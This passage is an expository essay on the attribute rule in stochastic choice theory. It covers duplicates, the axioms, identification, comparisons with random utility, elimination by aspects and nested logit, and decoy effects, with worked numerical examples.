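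The person is more likely to choose the option with the higher total. If *r* has a higher total than *s*, and *s* has a higher total than *t*, then *r* has a higher total than *t*. Each of the three holidays has a total of 2, so with equal intensities she would choose each option in any pair half the time. With unequal intensities, the choice probabilities also depend on which option has more of the shared attribute, and this can favour a different option in each pair.

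Equal intensities imply somewhat more than this. The equation has the form of what He and Natenzon call a moderate utility model, in which the probability depends on a difference in utility divided by a distance between the options. They prove that choices fit such a model exactly when they are moderately transitive. For example, if someone chooses *r* over *s* with probability 0.6 and *s* over *t* with probability 0.8, she must choose *r* over *t* with a probability above 0.6.

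Cycles look like a minor reason for allowing unequal intensities. Gul and colleagues write that a good deal of evidence suggests people's choices may be cyclic, but He and Natenzon, the second of whom also helped develop the attribute rule, quote a 1992 review that found weak and moderate transitivity to be "often satisfied, although a few exceptions have been noted". The example of Savage's child is a better reason, because the same review found frequent violations of strong transitivity. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the improved bicycle over the pony at least as reliably as over the plain bicycle.

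Even someone who always acts on a consistent ranking can produce a cycle in the choice probabilities. Suppose she draws a ranking of the three holidays each year and chooses according to it. She draws each of the rankings *r* over *s* over *t*, *s* over *t* over *r*, and *t* over *r* over *s* with probability 4/15, and the reverse of each with probability 1/15. Her choice probabilities are then the same as in the example, on every pair and on the full menu.

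He and Natenzon give the extreme case, in which only the first three rankings occur, each with probability 1/3. The probabilities of choosing *r* over *s*, *s* over *t* and *t* over *r* are then all 2/3. The holiday example approaches this case as we raise the 4s in the table. With 9s the probability is about 0.63, and larger values bring it as close to 2/3 as we like.

### Whose attributes?

The attributes in the rule are subjective, so two buses share an attribute only if the person choosing treats them as having something in common that matters to her.

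Consider a menu with a red bus, a yellow bus and a red train. One traveller cares only about the type of vehicle, with values of 3 for "bus" and 2 for "train". Another cares only about colour, with values of 2 for "red" and 3 for "yellow". Someone else cares about both and has all four values. If all intensities are 0 or 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Traveller cares about | Red bus | Yellow bus | Red train |
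|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Colour only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

For the traveller who cares about colour, the red bus and the red train are duplicates, and the two buses share no attribute. If the railway painted the train yellow, she would choose the red bus with probability 0.4 and each of the yellow vehicles with probability 0.3. The traveller who cares about the type of vehicle would choose with the same probabilities as before. For the traveller who cares about both, none of the original vehicles are duplicates, although the two buses share one attribute and the red bus shares another with the train.

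Likewise, if the traveller dislikes the seats on airline *s*, then *s* and *t* together no longer duplicate *r*, even though they fly to the same places.

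## Can attributes be recovered from choices alone?

Attributes depend on what the chooser cares about, so an analyst can't identify them from a product description. Gul and colleagues argue that the analyst can derive them from how often the chooser picks each option from each menu, and they count this among their main contributions. They prove this for an idealised setting with endless copies of very simple options. With a handful of real products, very different lists of attributes can fit the same choices equally well.

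### Duplicates and overlap

The derivation rests on two relations between sets of options, and neither definition mentions attributes. Two sets *A* and *B* are duplicates, written *A* ∼ *B*, if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of anything else:

$$p(c,A\cup C)=p(c,B\cup C)$$

for every set *C* that shares no options with *A* or *B*, and every option *c* in *C*.

In the airline example, *r* flies to both destinations, *s* only to the first and *t* only to the second, and the set {*s*, *t*} is a duplicate of *r*. An analyst could discover this without a route map by observing that replacing *r* with *s* and *t* leaves the choice probabilities of the other airlines unchanged, whichever other airlines are on the menu.

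Two sets overlap if they share an option, or if a duplicate of one shares an option with a duplicate of the other. Airlines *r* and *s* overlap because {*s*, *t*} is a duplicate of *r* and contains *s*. Airlines *s* and *t* don't overlap, because every duplicate of *s* flies only to the first destination and every duplicate of *t* only to the second. We write *A* ⊥ *B* when *A* and *B* do not overlap.

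If there are enough options, two sets overlap under the attribute rule exactly when they share an attribute. The analyst can therefore detect a shared attribute without knowing what it is.

### Two axioms

The first axiom, elimination of duplicates, concerns what happens when a menu already contains a duplicate of the set we add to it. The addition must not affect options that don't overlap with what was there:

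$$A\sim B'\subseteq B,\quad B\perp C,\quad c\in C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(c,B\cup C)=p(c,A\cup B\cup C)$$

Suppose another airline, *q*, flies only to a third destination, which the traveller likes as much as the other two. When only *r* and *q* are available, she chooses *q* with probability 1/3. Adding *s* and *t*, which together duplicate *r*, leaves the probability of *q* at 1/3. The axiom does not require the probability of an option to stay the same if it overlaps with the added options. If the menu contains *s* and *q*, adding an airline that flies only to the first destination cuts the probability of *s* from 1/2 to 1/4.

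The second axiom, weak independence, is context independence restricted to rivals that don't overlap with the sets we are comparing. If *A* ∪ *B* ⊥ *C* ∪ *D*, then

$$p(A,A\cup C)\ge p(B,B\cup C)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(A,A\cup D)\ge p(B,B\cup D)$$

Debreu's traveller violated full context independence because a red bus did better than the train against one other bus but worse against two. Weak independence excludes both comparisons because the other buses overlap with the red one. Against a ferry with value 5, she takes the red bus with probability 3/8 and the train with probability 2/7, and the bus also does better against any other rivals that are neither buses nor trains. So she has a stochastic preference for buses over trains if we leave other buses and trains out of the comparison.

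### The theorem

Gul and colleagues call an option an archetype if it has exactly one attribute, with intensity 1. Airline *s* is an archetype of "flies to the first destination". An attribute rule is complete if every attribute has at least two archetypes. They prove in Theorem 2 that a strongly rich random choice rule satisfies weak independence and elimination of duplicates if and only if it is a complete attribute rule.

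A further result shows that the values and intensities are practically unique. If one set of values *w* and intensities *η* fits a strongly rich, complete attribute rule, then another set fits it if and only if

$$\hat w_x=\alpha\,w_x\quad\text{and}\quad\hat\eta_x(a)=\beta_x\,\eta_x(a)$$

for some positive number *α* and a positive number *β*ₓ for each attribute. The analyst can rescale the numbers in these two ways, but she can't change anything else. Rescaling never turns a zero intensity into a positive one, so she also learns exactly which options have each attribute.

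An observer who recovers an attribute from choices does not learn what it means. If all the buses stop near the traveller's house and no other vehicle does, the observer can't tell from the choices whether the traveller cares about buses or about the short walk. The theory treats an attribute as the set of options that have it.

Strong richness has two parts. For every non-empty set *A*, every set *C* and every number *δ* strictly between 0 and 1,

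- some set *B* does not overlap with *C* and satisfies *p*(*A*, *A* ∪ *B*) = *δ*;
- some fine set *D* is a duplicate of *A* and has no options in common with *C*.

A set is fine if, whenever we divide one of its duplicates into parts, we can divide the set into parts that duplicate them one by one. The set {*s*, *t*} is fine, but airline *r* on its own is not, because we can divide its duplicate {*s*, *t*} into two airlines but can't divide *r*. Under an attribute rule, the fine sets are those made up entirely of archetypes.

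The first part extends the richness condition of Theorem 1 to rivals that don't overlap with a given set, and the second guarantees a supply of simple copies. Gul and colleagues give an example that meets both. Each option consists of a whole number that the person ignores, like the colour of a bus, and any positive number, which is the value of the option's only attribute. There is then an attribute for every possible value, with infinitely many copies of the option that has it.

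### How the proof builds the attributes

The proof that the two axioms imply an attribute rule is constructive, so it doubles as a recipe for an analyst who knows all the choice probabilities:

1. Find the archetypes. A set is fine exactly when none of its duplicates has more members, so a single option qualifies if no set of two or more options duplicates it. Airlines *s* and *t* qualify, but *r* does not.
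2. Put archetypes that duplicate each other into the same group. Each group defines an attribute. All the airlines that fly only to the first destination form one group, for example.
3. Pick one representative from each group. Different representatives never overlap, so on menus of representatives weak independence amounts to full context independence. These menus are also rich, so by Theorem 1 the choices follow a Luce rule. The Luce value of each representative becomes the value of its attribute.
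4. For every other option, find a duplicate that consists of archetypes, which strong richness supplies. The number of archetypes from each group is the option's intensity for that attribute. Airline *r* is worth one archetype from each group, so both its intensities are 1.

We still have to check that these values and intensities reproduce the original probabilities. In the menu of *r* and *s*, we can replace *r* with two new airlines, *s*′, which flies only to the first destination, and *t*′, which flies only to the second. Since this swap does not affect *s*, the probability of *r* must equal the combined probability of *s*′ and *t*′.

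If *s* and *t*′ were the only options on the menu, each would have probability 1/2, because the traveller likes the two destinations equally. Adding *s*′, a duplicate of *s*, leaves *t*′ at 1/2 by elimination of duplicates. *s* and *s*′ split the other half equally because they are interchangeable. So *s* has probability 1/4, and *r* has 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, as under the attribute rule.

The same method works for any menu. We replace every option with archetypes, give each group its share of the total value, and divide that share equally among the group's members on the menu. An option with an intensity of 4 gets four of these portions.

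### When there are only a few options

No real market meets the theorem's conditions. Strong richness requires infinitely many attributes, each with infinitely many archetypes, and many products have no archetypes at all. A hotel with a pool, for example, also has a location, a price and beds. Gul and colleagues acknowledge that some settings contain no single-attribute options, and say that the attribute rule still applies there but its parameters are not unique.

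Suppose the only data come from one menu of two options, and the person chooses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The options could have separate attributes worth 3 and 2. They could also share a single attribute, with intensities of 3 and 2. Or they could share an attribute worth 4 equally, while the first option has an extra attribute worth 1, which gives it a probability of 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.6. The three descriptions make different predictions about what happens when an exact copy of the second option joins the menu:

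| Attributes | First option | Second option and its copy, each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, worth 3 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| One shared, intensities 3 and 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| One shared equally, worth 4, and an extra one worth 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

So a company that wants to know how many customers an imitator would take from it can't find out from the original 60–40 split.

Observing more menus does not always identify the attributes. The café customer with Luce values of 5 for coffee, 3 for tea and 2 for juice could have a separate attribute for each drink, or a single attribute "drink" with intensities of 5, 3 and 2. Both descriptions give the same choice probabilities on every menu of these drinks, but they differ once the café adds a second coffee that she can't tell from the first. The probability of tea then stays at 0.3 with separate attributes and falls to 0.2 with a single attribute.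 This example shows why duplicates are essential to Gul and colleagues' characterisation, as a footnote in Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, remarks.

But with few options, even the definition of a duplicate can include pairs that it shouldn't. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose either option from any pair of a red bus, a blue bus and a train, and takes the train half the time when all three are available. If we replace the red bus with the train, only the blue bus's probability could change, and it is 1/2 against either one. The red bus and the train therefore count as duplicates. Adding a ferry that she likes as much as the train corrects the mistake, because the blue bus has probability 1/4 on a menu with the red bus and the ferry, but 1/3 on a menu with the train and the ferry.

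Counting parameters shows how general the problem is. With ten options, there could be a separate attribute for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of options. The values and intensities would then amount to 5,119 free numbers, but a complete record of the person's choice probabilities contains only 4,097.

### The analogy with subjective probability

Gul and colleagues reply that the same limitation affects other theories of choice, including Savage's theory of subjective probability. Suppose someone would rather bet on rain tomorrow than against it. Her probability of rain must be above 1/2, but it could be 0.6 or 0.9. An experimenter can measure it by offering bets on long series of coin tosses until he finds one she likes as much as the bet on rain. Without the coin, or some other way of dividing the world into unlikely events, many probabilities fit her choices. Few economists see this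 as a reason to reject Savage's theory.

They also point out that when there are few options, rules other than the attribute rule may satisfy the two axioms, but extending such a rule to a strongly rich set of options would violate at least one of them.

The analogy is a good defence of the theorem as mathematics, but it is less useful to someone with data. An experimenter can use a coin without knowing what the person believes about the weather, but to build an archetype he has to know which attributes the person cares about, which is what he was trying to find out. He could make any attribute rule complete by adding at most two archetypes per attribute, but he would again need the list of attributes first. Decisions in several steps are a partial exception, because different routes through a decision tree can lead to the same outcome and so provide duplicates automatically.

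### Recovering simpler structures

An analyst can learn more from finite data by assuming more. Kovach and Tserenjigmid study a model in which each option belongs to exactly one group, and the person chooses a group and then an option within it. Nested logit, a standard model in demand estimation, is a special case. Two options belong to the same group if the odds of choosing one over the other are the same on every menu. In real data the odds never match exactly, so Kovach and Tserenjigmid look for the grouping that comes closest to satisfying the model's conditions. They simulated choices among six options in two groups of three and added random errors to the choice probabilities. Their method found the right groups in all 1,600 trials with errors of up to 0.035, and in 391 of 400 trials with errors of up to 0.075.

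This method works for the traveller who ignores colour. Her odds between any two buses are always 1 to 1, while her odds of a bus against the train depend on the number of buses. But it gives the wrong answer for the airlines. The odds of *s* against *t* are 1 to 1 whether or not *r* is available, and the odds of *r* against each of them change when the other is added to the menu. The method would therefore put *s* and *t* in one group and *r* in another, although *s* and *t* have no destination in common and *r* shares one with each. This grouping even fits the airline probabilities exactly, if the person gives a value of 3 to *r*, 1 to *s* or *t* alone, and 3 to *s* and *t* together.

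Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that cross-nested logit, a common model with overlapping groups, can fit any choice probabilities if the analyst may choose the groups and parameters freely. The attribute rule is more restrictive because its intensities must stay the same on every menu.

Another approach is to observe the attributes directly. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) assume that the analyst sees choices for each set of attributes as well as for each menu. They suggest that online shops can collect such data when shoppers filter products by features like size or delivery time. In their models, when only one attribute is available, choices from single-option menus show how much attention it gets, and choices between two options show which ranks higher on it. The method needs few menus, but the analyst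 has to supply the list of attributes that Gul and colleagues hoped to derive.

### Tests on data

No study appears to estimate the attribute rule on choice data or directly test its two axioms. Comparisons of rival models tend to leave it out. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), for example, compares logit, nested logit, probit and a new model of fast and slow thinking on several experimental datasets. In one of them, 88 people chose between pairs of delayed payments. There were four payments, ranging from 7 Dutch guilders after a week to 10 guilders after seven weeks, and the data are the choice frequencies for the six pairs. An attribute rule for four options has up to 31 free parameters, so a good fit to six frequencies would be very little evidence for the rule.

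*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar and Boccardi, 2018) provides some indirect evidence from a large online experiment. The experiment varied the menus and the effort needed to consider the options, and random utility could not explain the behaviour of the participants as a group. Every attribute rule is a random utility rule, and so is any mixture of attribute rules. If each participant had followed an attribute rule, random utility should have fitted the group, however much their attributes differed. The result counts against the attribute rule when options take effort to consider, though it doesn't show which of the two axioms fails.

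Pooling people is riskier when the aim is to recover attributes. In the earlier example of the red bus, yellow bus and red train, suppose that half the travellers care only about vehicle type and half only about colour. Together they choose the red bus 25% of the time, the yellow bus 45% and the train 30%, exactly as a single traveller who cares about both would. On menus of two vehicles, the choice frequencies of the group and the single traveller never differ by more than about two percentage points. An analyst with pooled data could easily conclude that every traveller cares about both type and colour, when none of them does.

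Testing elimination of duplicates would be easier than recovering a full list of attributes. A researcher could check that swapping a red bus for a blue one leaves the probabilities of choosing a train and a ferry unchanged, and then see whether they stay the same when both buses are available. But telling a probability of 0.40 from one of 0.38 takes over 9,000 choices from each menu by the usual statistical standards, far more than one person can make in an experiment.

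## What does the attribute rule explain that other models do not, and what does it miss?

Gul and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that, for any finite set of options, the attribute rule describes almost exactly the same behaviour as random utility, which models choice as a lottery over rankings. So the rule explains nothing that random utility could not, but it often needs far fewer parameters, and it handles overlapping options that some older models can't. It also shares random utility's main weakness, because it can't describe a shopper who becomes more likely to buy one product after another is added to the shelf.

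### Attributes and rankings

By Theorem 3, every attribute rule is a random utility rule. We can see why with the alarm clocks from the Luce rule. Suppose each attribute has a clock that rings at a rate equal to its attribute value, and the attributes are ranked by the order in which their clocks ring. Each attribute also has a separate set of clocks, one for each option that has it, which ring at rates equal to the intensities. The options with the top attribute rank first, in the order their clocks for that attribute ring. The remaining options with the second attribute rank next, in the order their clocks for it ring, and so on.

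On any menu, the best option by this ranking is the one whose clock rings first for the highest-ranked attribute present. The probability that an attribute ranks highest is its share of the total attribute value on the menu. The probability that an option's clock for that attribute rings first is the option's share of the attribute's total intensity on the menu. Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over attributes gives the attribute rule.

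For the traveller choosing among three airlines, this construction produces four rankings, each with probability 1/4: *r*, *s*, *t*; *s*, *r*, *t*; *r*, *t*, *s*; and *t*, *r*, *s*. *r* is above *s* in three of them, so she chooses *r* over *s* with probability 3/4. *r* is first in two, so she chooses it from the full menu with probability 1/2.

The theorem also states that attribute rules can approximate any random utility rule as closely as we like. For example, the café customer draws one of three rankings each morning, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An attribute rule can approximate his choices using three attributes worth 5, 3 and 2, one for each ranking, with every drink having all three. Each attribute has an intensity of 10,000 in the drink its ranking puts first, 100 in the second and 1 in the third. Under this rule, he draws each attribute with the same probability as its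 ranking, and nearly always chooses the best available drink by that ranking. On every menu, his choice probabilities are within 0.6 percentage points of the original, and larger intensities shrink the gap further.

The attribute rule can closely approximate some random utility rules without matching them exactly. A customer who always chooses coffee over tea does not follow an attribute rule, because the rule gives every option on the menu some chance of being chosen. But no finite set of choices could distinguish her from someone who chooses tea one morning in a billion.

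This makes the attribute rule hard to test separately from random utility. If random utility fits a dataset, some attribute rule fits it just as well for practical purposes. Even with a thousand choices from one menu, the standard error on a probability of one half is about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in the café example. A sharper test requires restricting the attributes in advance, for instance by allowing only intensities of 0 and 1 or by limiting the number of attributes.

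The advantage of the attribute rule is therefore mostly that it needs fewer parameters. To describe Debreu's traveller with random utility, we need a probability for each of the 24 rankings of three buses and a train. With the attribute rule, we need only the 3:2 ratio of the two attribute values, which also predicts what she will do when the company paints a fourth bus. But this advantage disappears if we need an attribute for every ranking, as with the café customer.

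### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed a model called elimination by aspects, which looks much like the attribute rule. The person draws an aspect (a feature such as "has a pool") with a probability proportional to its value and discards every option that lacks it. If several options are left, she draws another aspect, and continues until only one option remains. Write *u*(*B*) for the value of the aspect that exactly the options in the set *B* have. Then

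$$p(a,A)=\frac{\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}u(B)\,p(a,A\cap B)}{\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}u(B)}$$

The probability *p* appears on both sides because the person applies the same procedure to the options that survive.

The models differ after the first draw. Suppose the airline traveller's only aspects are the two destinations. If she is offered *r* and *s*, drawing the first destination eliminates neither, since both airlines fly there. She keeps drawing until the second destination eliminates *s*, so she always chooses *r*, when she should choose it only 3/4 of the time.

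If we give *s* and *t* each a private aspect worth 1, and each destination is worth 3, she chooses *r* over *s* and *r* over *t* with probability 3/4, as required. But she then chooses *r* from the full menu with probability 9/16, when it should be 1/2.

No other values work either. To get 3/4 in both pairs, we need

$$u(r)+u(rt)=3\,[u(s)+u(st)],\qquad u(r)+u(rs)=3\,[u(t)+u(st)]$$

where *u*(*rs*) is the value of the aspect that only *r* and *s* have, and so on. Getting 1/2 on the full menu requires

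$$2u(r)+u(rs)+u(rt)=2\,[u(s)+u(t)+u(st)]$$

Adding the first two equations shows that the left-hand side of the third is also 3[*u*(*s*) + *u*(*t*)] + 6*u*(*st*). Since no value is negative, this and the third equation can both hold only if *u*(*s*), *u*(*t*) and *u*(*st*) are all zero, and then the other values must be zero too. The lowest probability for *r* that any values allow is 9/16, so elimination by aspects can't produce a probability close to the required one.

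The attribute rule seems right about airlines. Someone who has decided to fly to the first destination has no reason to favour an airline because it also flies somewhere else. For other choices, Tversky's procedure is more natural. In Savage's example, it needs only a small aspect "bell", which settles the child's choice between the two bicycles every time and barely affects the choice between a bicycle and the pony. The attribute rule needed intensities of 99 and 1 to come close to this result.

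Tversky proved that every elimination-by-aspects rule is a random utility rule, so attribute rules can approximate all elimination-by-aspects rules by Theorem 3. The airline example shows that elimination-by-aspects rules cannot approximate every attribute rule.

### Nested and cross-nested logit

Econometricians usually handle similar options with nested logit, which sorts them into separate groups, or nests. If *U*ᵢ is the total utility of the options on the menu that belong to group *i*, the probability of choosing an option *a* from that group is

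$$p(a,A)=\frac{U_i^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j U_j^{\lambda_j}}\cdot\frac{u(a)}{U_i}$$

The exponent *λ*ᵢ determines how much a group gains from extra members. If all exponents are 1, the model is the Luce rule. In Debreu's example with three colours of bus, the probability of choosing the train is 0.18 if the exponent for buses is 1, 0.28 if it is 0.5, and close to 0.4 if it is nearly 0.

The airlines don't fit into separate groups by destination, because *r* belongs with both *s* and *t*. Cross-nested logit allows this by dividing each option among several groups. Let *α*ₖ(*a*) be the share of option *a* that goes to group *k*, and define

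$$z_k(a)=\big(\alpha_k(a)\,u(a)\big)^{1/\lambda},\qquad p(a,A)=\sum_k\frac{Z_k^{\lambda}}{\sum_l Z_l^{\lambda}}\cdot\frac{z_k(a)}{Z_k}$$

where *Z*ₖ is the sum of *z*ₖ over the options on the menu. This has the same shape as the attribute rule, with *Z*ₖ^*λ* as the value of the group and *z*ₖ(*a*) as the intensity. The difference is that a group's value now depends on which of its members are on the menu.

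In the airline example, the two destinations are the groups, and every airline has *z* = 1 for each destination it serves. When *r* and *s* are on the menu, the first group contains two airlines and the second only one. With *λ* = 0.5, the groups' values are 1.41 and 1, and the traveller chooses *r* with probability 0.71. This probability approaches 0.75 as *λ* approaches 0, because the group values then stop depending on the number of airlines. Gul and colleagues regard fixed values as the main advantage of their rule, because with fixed values we can say how desirable an attribute is without naming a menu.

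The other difference is that the analyst usually supplies the groups in both logit models. A researcher studying car purchases could group cars by brand, body type or country of origin. Kovach and Tserenjigmid warn that the wrong grouping leads to wrong predictions about which cars compete.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that an unrestricted cross-nested logit, in which groups can overlap, can fit any choice probabilities, even ones that violate regularity. They show that choosing the shares *α* amounts to choosing a separate set of utilities for each menu, and then use a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable utilities always exist. So we learn nothing about the person from a good fit unless the analyst had independent reasons for the groups and parameters.

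In applied work, researchers usually require *λ* to be at most 1, which makes cross-nested logit a random utility model. Kovach and Tserenjigmid point out that Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire proved in 2013 that these restricted models can approximate every random utility rule. The attribute rule can too, so the two can describe the same range of behaviour but are parameterised differently.

### Duplicates outside economics

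In *LESS is More*, Andreea Bobu and colleagues used the attribute rule to improve how robots predict human movement. Robots often predict a person's path with the Luce formula, giving a path with reward *R* the value *e*^*R*, so many similar paths around the right side of an obstacle draw probability away from a lone path on the left. Bobu and colleagues first treated each path's list of features as its single attribute, so that paths with identical features share one portion of probability. Since real paths are rarely identical, they then replaced exact matching with a similarity score that falls smoothly as two paths' features move apart. A path's probability is proportional to *e*^*R* divided by its total similarity to all available paths. In an online study, 47.5% of participants chose the left path when there was one good path on each side. When another group saw two more paths on the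 right, 41% chose the left one, whereas the Luce formula predicted 23% and the new model predicted 47.5%. The result is strong evidence against the Luce formula, but with only 37 people in the second group, it can't show that the new model is exactly right. The new model also loses part of the original rule, because each path has only one attribute and can't overlap with two other paths for different reasons.

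Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, found a limit to this kind of correction. They studied software that uses the Luce formula to pick an answer from a list. When they added five paraphrases of a wrong answer, one system's accuracy fell from 88% to 56%. They proved that dividing an option's value by its number of copies removes the effect of exact copies, provided that the copies leave all the values unchanged. In this system, the paraphrases changed the values, raising a wrong answer above the right one in 32 of 100 cases, and the division corrected none of these. The attribute rule depends on the same condition, since its values must stay the same on every menu.

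### Decoys and compromises

Like every random utility rule, the attribute rule satisfies regularity, so adding an option to the menu can't make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Marketing researchers have found cases where it does. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often after the menu gains a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its competitor. In 1989, Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when a new, more extreme option makes it the middle choice.

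Simonson and Tversky demonstrated both effects in 1992. Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014), in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*, give these figures from their experiments:

| Product | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson microwave (cheaper, lower quality) | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic microwave | 43% | 60% |
| Second Panasonic, dominated by the first | – | 13% |
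| Minolta X-370 camera, $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Minolta MAXXUM 3000i, $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Minolta MAXXUM 7000i, $469.99 | – | 21% |

The first Panasonic gained 17 percentage points when the decoy appeared. The middle camera gained 7 points, although participants now chose a third camera a fifth of the time. Differences between participants can't explain these gains, because mixtures of attribute rules also satisfy regularity, meaning that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

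Many researchers define the compromise effect more loosely, as a shift in the odds towards the middle option. The attribute rule could produce such a shift if the cheapest and the most expensive camera shared an attribute that the middle one lacked, though it would have to be something odd like "being extreme". The new camera would then take its 21% entirely from the cheapest, leaving the middle camera at 50% and the cheapest at 29%, which is as close as the rule can get to these data.

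How much this matters depends on how common the effects are outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the attraction effect may be limited to products described by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. They report that the effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw the quality of a hotel room in a photo. Some experiments have found a repulsion effect, in which the decoy helps the competitor instead. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites two further studies that raised doubts about the scope of the attraction effect.

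However, Echenique and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Doyle and co-authors in a British grocery store. When customers chose between Heinz baked beans and the cheaper Spar brand, 19% chose Spar. After the researchers added a more expensive version of the Spar beans, 33% chose the original Spar. Shoppers knew these ordinary products, so the effect isn't purely an artefact of numerical ratings. Echenique and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Mochon and Frederick that attributes the compromise effect to how experimenters present the options rather than to a dislike of extremes.

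The attribute rule is therefore a poor model of people comparing specifications in a table, where decoys have the strongest effect. This failure matters less for products that people see or taste.

### Negative attributes

Gul and colleagues suggest repairing the model by allowing attributes to have negative values. In the original model every attribute has a positive value, but some features, such as a high price, put people off. With negative values, a decoy may help an option by sharing its drawback.

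Suppose that options *a*, *b* and a decoy *d* have attributes of their own worth 3, 2 and 0.6, and that *a* and *d* also share the attribute "high price", worth −1, with equal intensity. Without the decoy, the total value is 4 and *a* bears the whole drawback. With the decoy, the total is 4.6 and *a* bears only half:

$$p(a,\{a,b\})=\frac{3-1}{4}=0.50,\qquad p(a,\{a,b,d\})=\frac{3-0.5}{4.6}\approx0.54$$

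The probability of *b* falls from 0.50 to 0.43, and the decoy is chosen with probability 0.02. Adding the decoy raises the probability of *a*, which violates regularity, as the attraction effect requires.

But the same numbers give the decoy a negative probability on another menu. If only *b* and *d* are available, the whole drawback falls on the decoy, and its probability is (0.6 − 1)/1.6 = −0.25. Making the decoy's own attribute worth more than 1 would prevent this, but then *a* would no longer gain from the decoy's presence.

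One solution is to give the decoy a higher intensity of "high price". Suppose its intensity is 4, that of *a* is 1, and the decoy's own attribute is worth 1.2. When both are on the menu, *a* gets only a fifth of the drawback. Its probability still rises from 0.50 to 2.8/5.2, or about 0.54, and every menu of these options now has only positive probabilities.

This version can reproduce the microwave data. In one example that works, the Emerson has an attribute with value 57, the first Panasonic has one with value 143, and the second has one with value 111. The two Panasonics also share a high-price attribute with value −100, at intensity 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The predicted shares are then 57% and 43% for the original pair, and 27%, 60% and 13% for all three. The match is less impressive than it looks, because we adjusted four numbers to fit three independent ones. Gul and colleagues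 only sketch the idea and leave open which axioms would characterise it and which combinations of values are allowed.

### Order and focus

Other models give up regularity from the start. In Echenique and colleagues' perception-adjusted Luce model, a person considers the options in a fixed order, perhaps from the most familiar to the least. She takes each option with its Luce probability when she reaches it, and if she turns them all down she ends up with the default option, which is to choose nothing. If no two options are equally prominent, this gives

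$$p(a,A)=\mu(a,A)\prod_{c\text{ before }a}\big(1-\mu(c,A)\big),\qquad \mu(a,A)=\frac{u(a)}{S(A)}$$

where *S*(*A*) is the total utility of the options on the menu plus a term for choosing nothing.

Suppose a shopper considers Heinz beans first, with utility 6, and then Spar beans, with utility 2, and the term for choosing nothing is 0. She takes Heinz with probability 0.75 and Spar with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. If the store adds expensive Spar beans with utility 2, which she considers last, total utility rises from 8 to 10. The probability that she takes Heinz falls to 0.6, and the probability that she takes the original Spar rises to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The new beans make her less likely to take the original Spar when she reaches it, but she reaches it more often because she passes over Heinz more often.

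In this model, a decoy can never help the option that comes first. If the cheap, familiar product comes first, this agrees with a 1995 study by Heath and Chatterjee, which found that decoys help high-quality products more reliably than low-quality ones.

The model explains the direction of the attraction effect better than its size, but the effect it predicts is too small to match the microwave data. If *x* comes before *y*, the probability of *y* is *u*(*y*)(*S* − *u*(*x*))/*S*². As the total *S* grows, this rises only until *S* = 2*u*(*x*), where it equals *u*(*y*)/(4*u*(*x*)). A decoy can therefore help *y* only if *S* starts below 2*u*(*x*), and since *u*(*y*) can't be larger than the initial *S*, the decoy can never lift *y* to 1/2 or above. A person who starts at 43% can reach at most 44%. A group of different people can show a larger jump, up to about 57%, but the observed share was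 60%.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2019), in *The Focal Luce Model*, divide each menu into focal options, which stand out, and the rest. Focal options get a bonus:

$$p(a,A)=\frac{u(a)\,\big(1+\delta(A)\,\mathbf 1[a\in F(A)]\big)}{\sum_{b\in A}u(b)\,\big(1+\delta(A)\,\mathbf 1[b\in F(A)]\big)}$$

Here *F*(*A*) is the set of focal options, the indicator **1** equals 1 for focal options and 0 for others, and *δ*(*A*) is the size of the bonus on that menu. In a simpler version, both options on a two-option menu are focal, so the Luce rule holds for pairs.

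This fits the camera data easily. Let the utilities be 1 for the cheapest camera, 1 for the middle one and 0.95 for the most expensive. When all three are on offer, only the middle one is focal, and it gets a bonus of 1.6. The shares are then 22%, 57% and 21%. They would be the same if 35% of buyers considered only the middle camera while everyone else followed the Luce rule.

The focal set and the bonus can change from menu to menu, which makes this model much more flexible than the perception-adjusted one. Data can still refute it. On a menu of three, at least two options are both focal or both non-focal, and the odds between those two must be the same as when they are the only options. In the camera example, people offered only the cheapest and the most expensive camera should split almost evenly. *The Focal Multinomial Logit Model* applies the same idea to the prices and product ranges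 that firms choose.

Other models keep attributes or categories but change how people choose within them. In *Categorize and randomize* (2024), a person's choice of category doesn't depend on what the category contains, but the odds between two options within it can change with the other options available, so both effects are possible. In one of Basu Mallik and colleagues' two models, an option gets credit for its rank on each attribute, weighted by the attention that the attribute gets. A decoy can then reverse which of two options people choose more often, but the model can't produce the compromise effect. With three options, the credits for first, second and third place are in the ratio 3:2:1. An option that comes second on both price and quality therefore gets the average credit of two extremes that each come first on one and last on the other, so at least one of the extremes always does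 at least as well as the compromise.

### Choice overload

Regularity also rules out choice overload, in the sense that people choose the default option more often when the menu is longer. If leaving without buying is one of the options, adding jams to a shelf can't make an attribute-rule shopper more likely to choose it.

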